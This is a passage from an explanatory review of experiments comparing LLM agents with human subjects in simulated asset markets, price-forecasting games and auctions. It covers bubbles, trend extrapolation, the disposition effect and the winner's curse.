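None of the models gained much at the others' expense. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 674 units on average. The models' averages ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, even though Mistral Large had mispriced the share when trading with copies of itself.

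Ouyang and Sui ran markets that combined 12 copies of one model with 12 copies of another. Mispricing was much smaller when GPT-4o mini agents traded with DeepSeek V3 agents than when they traded only with each other. But some pairs of models mispriced the share about as badly as the worse of the two did on its own. Careful agents may have failed to stop some bubbles because a trader can sell only until it runs out of shares.

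### Human habits behind the prices

Ouyang and Sui's stronger evidence is about individual agents. They looked for habits that researchers have documented in human investors, and found several.

Ouyang and Sui found that AI agents showed the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The price a trader paid should not affect this decision, because only future returns matter. Agents whose shares were worth more than their average purchase price were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to try to sell more shares than they tried to buy, compared with agents whose shares were worth the same or less. After allowing for the agents' own price forecasts, the difference was about 2 to 3 points.

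That effect is small, and part of it may not be a bias. Ouyang and Sui treat the shares that agents receive at the start as bought for 14, so an agent that has bought nothing since has a "gain" exactly when the price is above 14, which is also when a rational trader should sell. Accounting for forecasts helps, but does not fully distinguish an agent that is attached to its purchase price from one that knows what the share is worth.

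There is clearer evidence that agents extrapolate, meaning that they expect recent price changes to continue. After a 10% price rise, agents raised their forecast of the current period's return by about 1.2 percentage points and of the total return over ten periods by about 6.1 points (estimated coefficients 0.121 and 0.608). Older price changes mattered less, especially for the longer forecasts. The asset's value was fixed at 14, so a rise above that is a reason to expect the price to fall eventually.

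The ten-period figure averages only about 0.6 points per period, half the effect on the current period. The agents therefore seem to expect a trend to continue but weaken, although Ouyang and Sui describe the larger ten-period figure as an amplification of the bias. Their figures also pool all the models. A market where the price never moves contributes almost nothing to an estimate of how agents respond to price changes, so the size of the pooled effect must come mostly from markets where prices moved, though Ouyang and Sui say the pattern holds for both stable and bubble-prone models.

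Agents were similarly optimistic in the markets that Henning and colleagues called rational. With GPT-4o agents, the price averaged 14.9, but forecasts for ten periods ahead averaged 17.1. Such a forecast justifies only a small overpayment, because at 5% interest an agent that expected to sell for 17.1 in ten periods should pay at most 15.9 today. Agents can therefore have biased forecasts while the market price stays close to the asset's value, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. Henning and colleagues judged the models mainly by market prices, whereas Ouyang and Sui also looked for biases in forecasts and orders.

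How agents act on their forecasts also matters. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, an agent whose forecast of the current period's price rise was 10 percentage points higher was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. They contrast this with a finding by Giglio and colleagues (2021) that human investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their stated beliefs. People put off trading, pay fees and lose interest. An agent writes its forecast and then its orders in a single response, so it produces the orders from text that includes the forecast.

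The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because Giglio and colleagues studied real investment portfolios, not a 20-period game. The people in Henning and colleagues' markets would be a better comparison because they also gave forecasts, although they did so after entering their orders.

Together, these habits can help a bubble grow. When the price rises, agents forecast further rises and submit more buy orders, which push the price up again. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, an excess of 100 bids over offers predicted a price rise of roughly 1 to 2 units in the next period. Smith, Suchanek and Williams had found the same relationship among people. Agents also traded more when their forecasts differed more, as theories of human markets predict.

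These parallels are weaker evidence of human-like thinking than the forecasts are, because the price is likely to rise when many traders want to buy and few want to sell, whatever their reasons.

The agents' notes suggest that some agents knew the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui had DeepSeek, another language model, score the notes from 0 to 1 for twenty ways of thinking that theorists have linked to bubbles. When the price was above 14, scores for planning to resell at a higher price were about 0.2 higher than at other times. Scores for following price trends rose almost as much.

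However, the model that scored the notes also saw the price and the fundamental value, which could have influenced its scores. Ouyang and Sui also counted every period with a price above 14 as a bubble, even if the price was only 15. By that standard, many periods in the markets that Henning and colleagues considered rational would count as bubbles too.

### Telling agents how to trade

To test whether these twenty ways of thinking cause bubbles, Ouyang and Sui added instructions to every agent's prompt. For each way of thinking, one version of the instruction encouraged it and another discouraged it. The table shows some of the results. With no added instruction, the result was 17.0.

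| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends over news about value | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.1 | 16.8 |

These numbers are almost certainly average prices, although Ouyang and Sui describe them as scores for each way of thinking. Those scores run from 0 to 1, and the figure without instructions is the same for all twenty.

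Some instructions to the AI traders changed the price a lot. Without an added instruction, the average price was about 3 above the fundamental value. Encouraging agents to follow trends, resell at a profit or believe in a new era raised the gap to more than 8, and discouraging extrapolation cut it to 0.7. But most of the instructions made little difference. Nine of the twenty that discouraged a way of thinking lowered the price by a statistically significant amount, and only four of those that encouraged one raised it.

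The last two rows show that a human bias can also reduce a bubble, so an agent with more human biases will not necessarily create larger ones. Encouraging agents to fear losses brought the average price down to 14.1, lower than any of the discouraging instructions did. Encouraging the disposition effect also seemed to lower the price, though this result could be due to chance. Both results make sense, since traders who fear losses are reluctant to buy an overpriced share, and traders who are quick to sell at a gain add to supply when the price rises.

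In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gives each agent a trading strategy in its prompt. Typical prompts describe the agent as a momentum trader who follows price trends or a value investor who focuses on fundamental analysis. The agents followed these instructions even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that agents do not try to make money unless told to, and that whether a market has bubbles depends on the mix of strategies.

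In one of his designs, a share worth 28 starts at a price of 56 and has no final payout date, so the argument that works backwards from the last period doesn't apply. The traders are two agents without a special strategy, two optimists and two market makers, which offer to buy slightly below the market price and sell slightly above it. But a high starting price doesn't always last. In an example market that also opened at 56, the price was 28 after one round and 29 two rounds later. Although its prompt listed the share's value as unavailable, a speculator in that market calculated the value of 28 from the dividend and the interest rate and offered to sell at 29.50.

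In another market, Lopez-Lira let agents send messages, told two of them to act as influencers who try to manipulate the price, and told four others to follow the herd. The influencers praised the share while the price rose from 28 to 30.80, then called it overpriced, and the price fell.

These markets are weaker evidence about whether LLM agents create bubbles on their own. If an agent buys at a high price because its prompt tells it to be optimistic, the experimenter has supplied the behaviour that the experiment is meant to explain. The same objection applies to the markets in which Ouyang and Sui told agents to chase trends, though less to the markets they ran without that instruction. The instructed markets do show that a firm can make the same model add to bubbles or resist them by changing a few sentences in its prompt.

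## How do AI agents forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts?

The traders in the last section both forecast prices and placed orders, so a bubble could have come from their forecasts or their trading. Economists separate the two with learning-to-forecast experiments, such as the importers' market described earlier. In these experiments, people only forecast, and a computer places the orders that follow from their forecasts. The forecasters see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's forecasts or the formula that turns the average forecast into a price.

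### Two markets that differ by one sign

The importers' market is one half of an experiment by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. In the other half, six people advise traders who buy a good in order to resell it. A high forecast makes these traders buy more, which pushes the price up. Apart from a little random noise, the two rules are:

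importers: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

traders: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in both markets. But an average forecast of 80 leads to a price of about 41 in the importers' market and about 79 in the traders' market. Economists call the importers' case negative feedback and the traders' case positive feedback.

In both markets the price ends up about 19 away from 60. Forecasters who said 80 miss by 39 in the importers' market and earn nothing. In the traders' market they miss by less than 1 and earn about 98% of the maximum, so they have little reason to change their forecasts. If everyone then forecasts the last price, the gap to 60 shrinks by about 5% a period and takes 14 periods to halve.

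Earlier experiments in Amsterdam had also compared the two kinds of market, but people had to forecast further ahead in one than in the other. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues removed this difference in the new experiment so that only the direction of the feedback could explain the results, as they write in an early account, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004). They recruited 78 people, mostly students, and divided them into 13 groups.

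In the importers' market, where feedback was negative, prices in the six groups soon settled near 60. In the traders' market, where feedback was positive, people in the seven groups agreed with one another almost immediately, but not on 60. Most of these prices drifted slowly above and below 60, and two seemed to hover around a different level. A single odd forecast had little effect in the importers' market but could set off a larger swing in the traders' market. Nearly everyone in both markets still earned close to the maximum.

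### Rules of thumb, and switching between them

Many people's forecasts fit a simple formula, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also used to describe their AI agents:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × last price change

Suppose the price has just risen from 66 to 70, and a forecaster had expected 68. A fundamentalist ignores these numbers and forecasts the fundamental value, 60. A naive forecaster repeats the last price, 70. An adaptive forecaster moves part of the way from the old forecast to the last price, say to 69. A trend-follower expects the rise to continue and might forecast 74. In the human groups, the weight on the last price change (c in the formula) averaged 0.67 with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback.

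People also change their forecasting rules. *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) proposes a model in which forecasters move towards the rules that have recently been most accurate. This heuristic switching can reproduce three patterns from human experiments: a slow approach to a stable price, lasting swings, and swings that die out.

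It also explains the difference between the two markets. With positive feedback, trend-followers forecast well while a price is rising, so others copy them, and the higher forecasts prolong the rise. With negative feedback, a shared forecast of a rise causes a fall, so trend-followers forecast badly and abandon the rule. In *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics*, Hommes (2025) considers trend-following destabilising and discusses how economic policy could shift people towards adaptive forecasting.

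### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the two markets

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into both markets. They tried every combination of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and three memory lengths, showing agents their last one, three or five explanations.

Agents with at least three explanations in memory reproduced the main difference between the two markets in the human experiments. Prices settled at 60 in the importers' market, but in the traders' market they took longer to settle there or settled at another price. GPT-4's prices took 10 to 15 periods to settle in the importers' market, not much longer than people's. In the traders' market, GPT-3.5's prices swung widely and took much longer than people's to reverse direction, while GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60, as in one human group. The temperature setting affected the results less than memory did.

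The price paths alone are modest evidence of human-like forecasting, because the price formulas produce part of the contrast between the two markets. Even six naive forecasters would make prices zigzag under negative feedback and drift under positive feedback. The estimated forecasting rules are better evidence, because they show that both models, like people, followed trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback. GPT-4's weight on the last price change was close to the human average, and GPT-3.5's was higher.

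But the agents were less varied than people. With positive feedback, the human forecasters formed two clusters, one that added the trend to the last price and one that was more adaptive. The agents had no trend-adding cluster. With negative feedback, the human forecasters followed no common rule, while the agents all appeared to be naive. The zigzagging prices fit this, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also write in their discussion that agents were less naive than people in this market.

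One GPT-3.5 bubble seems to have burst by accident. In period 39, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, but its forecast was 2.5 below its previous one. The price stopped rising, and over the next few periods the other agents began to lower their forecasts too. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the agent's explanation and its forecast to the high sampling temperature. The mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about treating an agent's written explanation as the cause of its forecast.

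Language models also follow trends when their forecasts cannot affect the price. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that model forecasts extended recent trends too far, even though the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. Changing the prompt did little to prevent this. *Generative Agents and Expectations* (Gusella and Vicario, 2025) had a language model choose between fundamentalist and trend-following strategies for the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2020. Its choices resembled earlier estimates of how real investors were split between the two. This second result is weaker evidence, because the model's training text probably covers what the index did in those years.

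### A market where prices approached 1,000

A 2008 experiment by Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues produced much larger bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) describes its results and repeats it with 15 language models. Six forecasters advise pension funds for 50 periods on a share that pays an average dividend of 3, while cash earns 5% interest. The share's fundamental value is therefore 3 / 0.05 = 60.

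The pension funds' market uses the same formula as the traders' market, without the noise, but today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's price. In period 10, for instance, forecasters know the prices up to period 9 and forecast the price in period 11. Looking two periods ahead makes trend-following much more explosive. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 62. In the traders' market, trend-followers expect another rise of 2 and forecast 64, which makes the price 63.8, so the trend weakens slightly. In the pension funds' market, they expect two more rises of 2 and forecast 66, which makes the price 65.7, a rise of 3.7.

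No forecast can exceed 1,000, though forecasters learn of this limit only when they try to pass it. The limit keeps the price below about 955. Five of the six human groups produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In some groups the price came close to the maximum before crashing.

A rising price can be consistent with rational expectations. At a price of 160, a dividend of 3 is a return of less than 2%. But if the gap of 100 between the price and the fundamental value grows by 5%, the owner also gains 5, and the total of 8 is 5% of 160. So if everyone expects the gap to keep growing by 5% a period, the share earns as much as cash and the forecasts come true. Economists call this a rational bubble. Saxena and colleagues call a bubble speculative if the gap grows significantly faster than 5% a period. They also test whether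 each forecaster's errors are biased, meaning that the errors follow a pattern instead of averaging out.

The table compares people with three of the models, each in markets made up of six copies of the same model. Saxena and colleagues report overpricing as a multiple of 60, but the table shows the equivalent prices.

| | People | Qwen3-14B | o3-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markets | 6 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
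| Markets with a bubble | 83% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average price | 204 | 255 | 430 | 60 |
| Average highest price | 790 | 919 | 913 | 60 |
| Periods from start of bubble to peak | 15.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | – |
| Periods from peak to half the peak price | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.7 | – |
| Bubbles that were speculative | 80% | 95% | 100% | – |
| Biased forecasters | 69% | 75% | 83% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, comes closest to the human results overall. Its bubbles are about as frequent as people's and only somewhat larger, and a similar share of its agents are biased. But its prices rose quickly and fell slowly, whereas prices in the human markets rose slowly and crashed quickly. The human averages are uncertain because they come from only six markets.

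### Three groups of models

The 15 models fall into three groups. Five produced bubbles: OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and OLMO-Think, a small reasoning model from the research institute Ai2. Qwen3-32B produced bubbles in only 40% of its markets, while each of the other 14 models had the same outcome in all of its markets.

The bubbles of o3 mostly failed the test for being speculative, more likely because the test had too few periods to work with than because the bubbles were rational. In a rational bubble, the gap between price and fundamental value grows by 5% a period, so it takes 14 periods to double. o3's bubbles took about eight periods to peak, and its highest prices averaged about 810, so they cannot have grown at that rate from anywhere near 60.

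Seven other models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemma, formed no bubbles but did not have rational expectations either. Prices stayed fairly close to 60, averaging from about 58 for Gemma to 76 for GPT-4o Mini, but at least 79% of each model's agents were biased. These models would look more rational than people if judged only by bubbles, but they look less rational when judged by bias.

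The last three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast the fundamental value or a value very close to it. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, and still did so when Saxena and colleagues changed its temperature and memory, although they ran most of those variations only once.

Greater capability therefore did not consistently make models less prone to bubbles. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model of middling ability, which can spot an accelerating trend but not settle on the fundamental value, and that the model must also be willing to make bold forecasts. They measured boldness by showing every model the same price history, which rose from 53.65 to 67.47 over six periods, and asking for a forecast. They measured ability by combining scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

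The bubble-forming models did tend to combine middling ability with bold forecasts, but this pattern across 15 models doesn't test the explanation. The explanation has some support from an experiment in which Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles once its reasoning was turned off.

These bubbles are far larger than any that Henning and colleagues saw when AI agents placed orders. Both the models and the markets differ. Traders who place orders can spend only the cash they have, while in a forecasting experiment a formula sets the price with no such limit.

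### The same six models, different outcomes

Saxena and colleagues then put one agent from each of six models into the same market. Two of the models, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, always formed bubbles among their own copies. Gemma and R1-Llama, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were biased but formed none. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or near 60. In 50 runs that differed only in the random draws behind the agents' answers, the market produced:

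| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings mainly in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with large swings mainly in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and little volatility | 30% |

About half the runs produced a bubble, even though only two of the six models did so on their own. The late bubbles show that 25 fairly calm periods did not guarantee another 25.

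In the single-model markets, copies of every model except Gemini-3-Flash also disagreed somewhat with each other, but this random variation almost never changed whether a bubble formed. In the mixed market, small early differences seem to have decided whether the trend-followers or the more cautious agents set the direction. Lower temperatures did not make the outcome predictable. Bubbles formed in 55% of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 41% of 17 runs at 0.7, though none of those came late.

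The cautious models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, did not keep forecasting 60 during the bubbles. If they had, the price could never have passed 660, even with the other four agents forecasting the limit of 1,000, but it rose well above 660.

But this is only one mix of models. When five of the six agents were Qwen3-14B, every run produced a bubble, so mixing models does not always make a market unpredictable. Nobody has yet worked out which mixes do.

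### One careful model among five trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues placed one cautious model, either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini, in markets with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting the fundamental value, but stopped as the price moved away from it and they earned less. People sometimes do the same; in one of the earlier human experiments, a participant forecast the fundamental price for four periods before starting to follow the trend.

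| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B agent | Periods to peak | Periods from peak to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini first averaged the fundamental value with the trend, then gradually came to rely on the trend alone. It was less accurate than its neighbours. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate the other agents' forecasts and the resulting price, which made it more accurate than its neighbours. It sometimes used the price formula, even though its instructions did not contain it.

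Bubbles rose and fell faster with Gemini-3-Flash, and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini, than with six Qwen3-14B agents. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less so. That fairly describes how sharply prices moved, but Gemini-3-Flash mainly sped up the fall, since prices peaked only about half a period sooner. A bubble that collapses sooner may also leave the share overpriced for less time.

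They also write that Gemini-3-Flash exploited the other agents. This seems too strong, because forecasters earn points for accuracy and do not take points from each other. The Qwen3-14B agents earned only about 4% less alongside Gemini-3-Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini.

A model can forecast perfectly among its own copies and still join a bubble, because 60 is the right forecast only if the others also choose it. Suppose the five Qwen3-14B agents all forecast 500. If the sixth agent also forecasts 500, the price is about 479. If it forecasts 60, the price is about 409, which is 70 points lower but still almost seven times 60. The agent would then earn nothing, because its forecast would be so far off. To earn points, it has to forecast a high price, which helps to keep the price high.

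A market of identical AI agents doesn't show how they forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts. When six Gemini-3-Flash agents all forecast 60, they are all exactly right, but so would be six programs that can only print 60. The agents and the programs would behave differently only if another participant forecast a different number.

So following the trend was a reasonable response to the other agents, though neither model came close to full rationality. An agent that correctly anticipated the others would have earned nearly 1,300 points a period. Gemini-3-Flash earned 41% of that, and GPT-5 Mini earned 25%.

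Whether anticipating others' forecasts does harm depends on the feedback. In the importers' market, the best reply to five forecasts of 80 is 46, as in the earlier example, which brings the price closer to 60. In the traders' market, it is about 79, which helps keep the price where it is. Gemini-3-Flash's ability to anticipate others, which made it successful among trend-followers, might therefore calm a market with negative feedback, but Saxena and colleagues tested only positive feedback.

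Their design also gives forecasters no way to profit from knowing that a price is too high. They can only predict bubble prices or give up their earnings, whereas a trader who owns shares can sell them.

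## Do AI bidders make the same mistakes as human bidders?

In the pension funds' market, the best forecast depended on what the other forecasters expected. Similarly, the best bid in an auction often depends on what the other bidders do. But under some auction rules, one bid is best whatever the others do, so a researcher can recognise a mistake without knowing what the bidder believed about its rivals.

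### What to bid under each set of rules

Suppose three people bid for one item in a first-price auction. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Someone who values the item at 30 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 30, so she should bid less, although a lower bid is less likely to win.

If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 and both rivals bid two-thirds of their values, a bidder with a value of 30 does best by bidding 20. That bid wins 25% of the time and earns 10 when it wins, for an average profit of 2.5, the highest of any bid. A bid of 25 wins about 39% of the time but earns only 5, for an average of about 2.0, while a bid of 15 earns 15 but wins only 14% of the time, for an average of 2.1. Bidding two-thirds of one's value is therefore the best reply to rivals who do the same. With five bidders, the share rises to 80%.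 These figures assume that a bidder cares only about average profit, and a cautious one may sensibly bid more to improve her chances.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 30 does best to bid 30. If she bids 35 instead, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 30 and 35, and she then wins at a loss. Bidding 25 makes a difference only when the highest rival bid is between 25 and 30, in which case she misses a profit.

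In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises in steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. A bidder who values the item at 30 should stay until the price reaches 30, so the result is the same as in a second-price auction. But Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity*, drawing on a 2017 theory by the economist Shengwu Li, that the clock makes the right choice easier to see. At a price of 20, leaving earns her nothing, and staying can't do worse because she can still leave before the price passes 30. With a sealed bid, she has to compare bidding 30 with her other possible bids, for each bid her rivals might make.

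*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collects the evidence that people depart from these predictions in regular ways. People tend to bid more than the equilibrium amount in first-price auctions and more than the item is worth to them in second-price auctions. In a 1993 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. People bid truthfully more often under the clock. In Li's own experiment, about two-thirds of bids were truthful under the clock, compared with about half in the second-price auction.

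### Why winning can be bad news

So far, each bidder has known what the item is worth to her. But when oil companies bid for drilling rights, each has only an estimate of how much oil there is, though the oil is worth much the same to all of them. Economists call this a common-value auction.

Suppose three bidders make estimates that are equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 20 in either direction. On average, the three errors divide the range from −20 to 20 into four equal parts, so the lowest estimate is 10 too low, the middle one is right and the highest is 10 too high. Kagel and Levin (2001) give the general formula in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*:

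average error of the highest estimate = (n − 1)/(n + 1) × largest possible error,

where n is the number of bidders. With four bidders the highest estimate is 12 too high on average, and with seven it is 15 too high. If everyone in a first-price auction simply bids their own estimate, the winner of the three-bidder auction loses 10 on average. This is the winner's curse, the loss made by a winner who ignores that winning suggests an over-optimistic estimate. To avoid it, each bidder should bid as if her own estimate were the highest.

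People often overbid when they are unsure what an item is worth. In a 1983 classroom experiment that Kagel and Levin describe, MBA students bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. The students' average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In Kagel and Levin's own auctions, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90 per auction, and 40% of them went bankrupt.

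Experience only partly protects people from the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied bidders who had taken part in such auctions before. In groups of three or four they made an average profit of $4.32, but in groups of six or seven they lost an average of $0.54, because they bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid more cautiously. Some of the improvement with experience comes from the worst bidders going bankrupt and dropping out, as Kagel and colleagues (1989) note in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*. According to Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, the curse fades only for extremely experienced bidders, and managers of construction firms did no better in the laboratory than students.

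### Five models and seven auctions

The September 2026 version of Shah and colleagues' paper compares five models with people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without first working through a problem at length. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which works through the problem before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small model from Meta. Three copies of one model, each prompted to maximise its expected profit, bid against each other in a single auction.

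Shah and colleagues used seven auction formats. In some auctions, bidders' private values were unrelated. In others, they were partly shared, so a bidder with a high value could expect rivals to have high values too. Other auctions had a common value. One version of the clock auction showed how many rivals had dropped out, and another hid this number.

Published experiments usually report averages and percentages instead of individual bids, so Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the human results. For each private-value experiment, they assumed a mixture of people who bid near, above and below the theoretical amount, chose the mixture to match the published figures, and simulated bids from it. They measured error as the average distance between the actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. If the theoretical bid averages 20 and bidders miss it by an average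 of 2, the error is 10%. The human figures for common-value auctions are based on published profits.

The table gives the errors in per cent. A dash means that a model produced no more than eight usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, unrelated private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
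| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, partly shared values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, unrelated private values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, exits shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o made between 92 and 291 usable bids in each format. The other models made at most 90 per format, and only about 30 in the common-value auctions. GPT-5-mini has no clock results because it gave the best strategy directly and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

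### The size and direction of the errors

Shah and colleagues first asked whether agents' errors were as large as people's. For the five private-value formats, they estimated a range around each human figure to account for uncertainty in the published statistics. GPT-4o's errors fell within the human range once, those of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash twice each, and those of the other two models never. They conclude that nobody should use these agents to predict how large people's errors will be.

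That advice is sound, but the table is a poor guide to how close a particular model comes. The human first-price figure is from auctions with five bidders, while the agents bid in groups of three. For someone with a value of 30, the theoretical bid is 24 in a group of five and 20 in a group of three. Bidding the full 30 is therefore a 25% error in the larger group and a 50% error in the smaller one, so similar percentages do not mean similar bids. The reconstruction is also unreliable here, because one part of the appendix treats three-quarters of the human first-price bids as equilibrium bids, and another says that people's bids were essentially equal to their values.

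In first-price auctions, the three large non-reasoning models mostly bid too high, as people do. In second-price auctions, most models erred in the opposite direction from people. About 92% of people's non-truthful bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's deviating bids were too low (counting only bids more than 2% away from the value), as were 94% of Llama-3-8B's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred in the same direction as people, with about two-thirds of its deviating bids too high, but it also mostly bid too low when values were partly shared.

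The short plans that agents write before bidding suggest a reason. In a second-price auction, one GPT-4o agent wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." This would make sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, bidding against two others, bid about 82% of its value under first-price rules, which is too high, and 88% under second-price rules, which is too low. The same habit of bidding a little below value can therefore lead agents to overbid in first-price auctions, as humans do, and underbid in second-price auctions, where humans overbid.

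Practice might also explain part of the difference. The human figures leave out the earliest rounds, while each agent had only one attempt. People, too, have sometimes bid well below value in their first few auctions. But when Shah and colleagues let GPT-4o bid for 15 rounds and see the results, its errors did not shrink under either set of sealed-bid rules.

### Which auctions are hardest

The third test was only whether the auctions that are hard for people are also hard for agents. Shah and colleagues ranked the five private-value formats by error and compared the rankings pair by pair. GPT-4o's ranking matched the human one on eight of the ten pairs, which gives a rank correlation of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. One of the two mismatches means little, because the human errors in that pair were nearly equal, at 5.8% and 5.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had a rank correlation of 0.67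 on the four formats for which they had enough bids.

*Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory* (Zhu, Horton and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, reported that LLM agents behaved like human bidders in many ways. The later version makes the narrower claim that some models reproduce the human ranking. Shah and colleagues suggest using agents to screen auction designs before testing them on people. All their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a comparable human study.

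GPT-5-mini made almost no errors, so there was too little to rank. Llama-3-8B made many, but its ranking of the three sealed-bid formats was the exact reverse of the human ranking.

With only five formats, about 12% of random rankings would match the human ranking at least as well as GPT-4o's did. The correlation stayed positive when Shah and colleagues resampled the bids and varied the human reconstruction, but these checks can't make up for the small number of formats.

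Agents could also match part of the human ranking without understanding the rules. With three bidders, an agent that ignores the payment rule and always bids 85% of its value has an error of 27.5% in a first-price auction and 15% in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction looks harder, as it does for people. If it always bids 45% of its value, the errors are 32.5% and 55%, and the ranking reverses. The ranking matches the human one for any fixed share above 80% and reverses for any share below that. Llama-3-8B's results look much like the 45% case, since most of its bids were too low in both auctions. The agreement on first-price and second-price auctions is therefore weak evidence that the models find the same things difficult as people do.

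The clock results are harder to explain this way. An agent that always aimed for 85% of its value would also leave the clock too early, yet GPT-4o's error under the clock was below 1%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar improvement with unrelated private values. GPT-4o bid $3.30 below its value on average in the sealed auction but only $0.50 below under the clock, and for Gemma 3 the gap fell from $5.30 to $0.30. Agents left at about the right price whether or not they had stated the rule for when to leave. However, a clock auction doesn't record how high the winner would have gone, so only the losers' errors can be measured.

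### The winner's curse among agents

All five models made larger errors in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. This is the most consistent similarity to people in Shah and colleagues' results, but bidders who had never thought about the winner's curse would probably show the same pattern. If three bidders all bid their own estimates, the first-price winner pays the highest estimate, which is 10 too high on average, while the second-price winner pays the middle estimate, which is right on average.

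GPT-5-mini's errors are more surprising because it bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value. In the common-value auctions, its errors were 30% and 15%.

Shah and colleagues also varied the number of GPT-4o bidders. In first-price auctions, winners lost 2.5 on average with four bidders and 5.6 with seven, and no winner in the sample made a profit with seven. In second-price auctions, winners earned 1.3 on average with four bidders and lost 2.8 with seven. The first-price loss grew by about 3, and the average error of the highest estimate grows by the same amount, from 12 to 15. The agents therefore seem to have made little or no allowance for the extra rivals.

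In this respect GPT-4o resembled human beginners more than experienced bidders, who made money in small groups. Shah and colleagues cite the 1986 experiment for average losses of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, but Kagel and Levin's own survey reports the $4.32 profit and $0.54 loss given above.

The agents' auctions were also unusual because the item was always worth between 20 and 29, while estimates could be wrong by up to 20. A bidder who knew that range should have mostly ignored its estimate, and could have avoided losses by never bidding above 20. For most estimates in Kagel and Levin's design, knowing the range did not help the bidder in this way.

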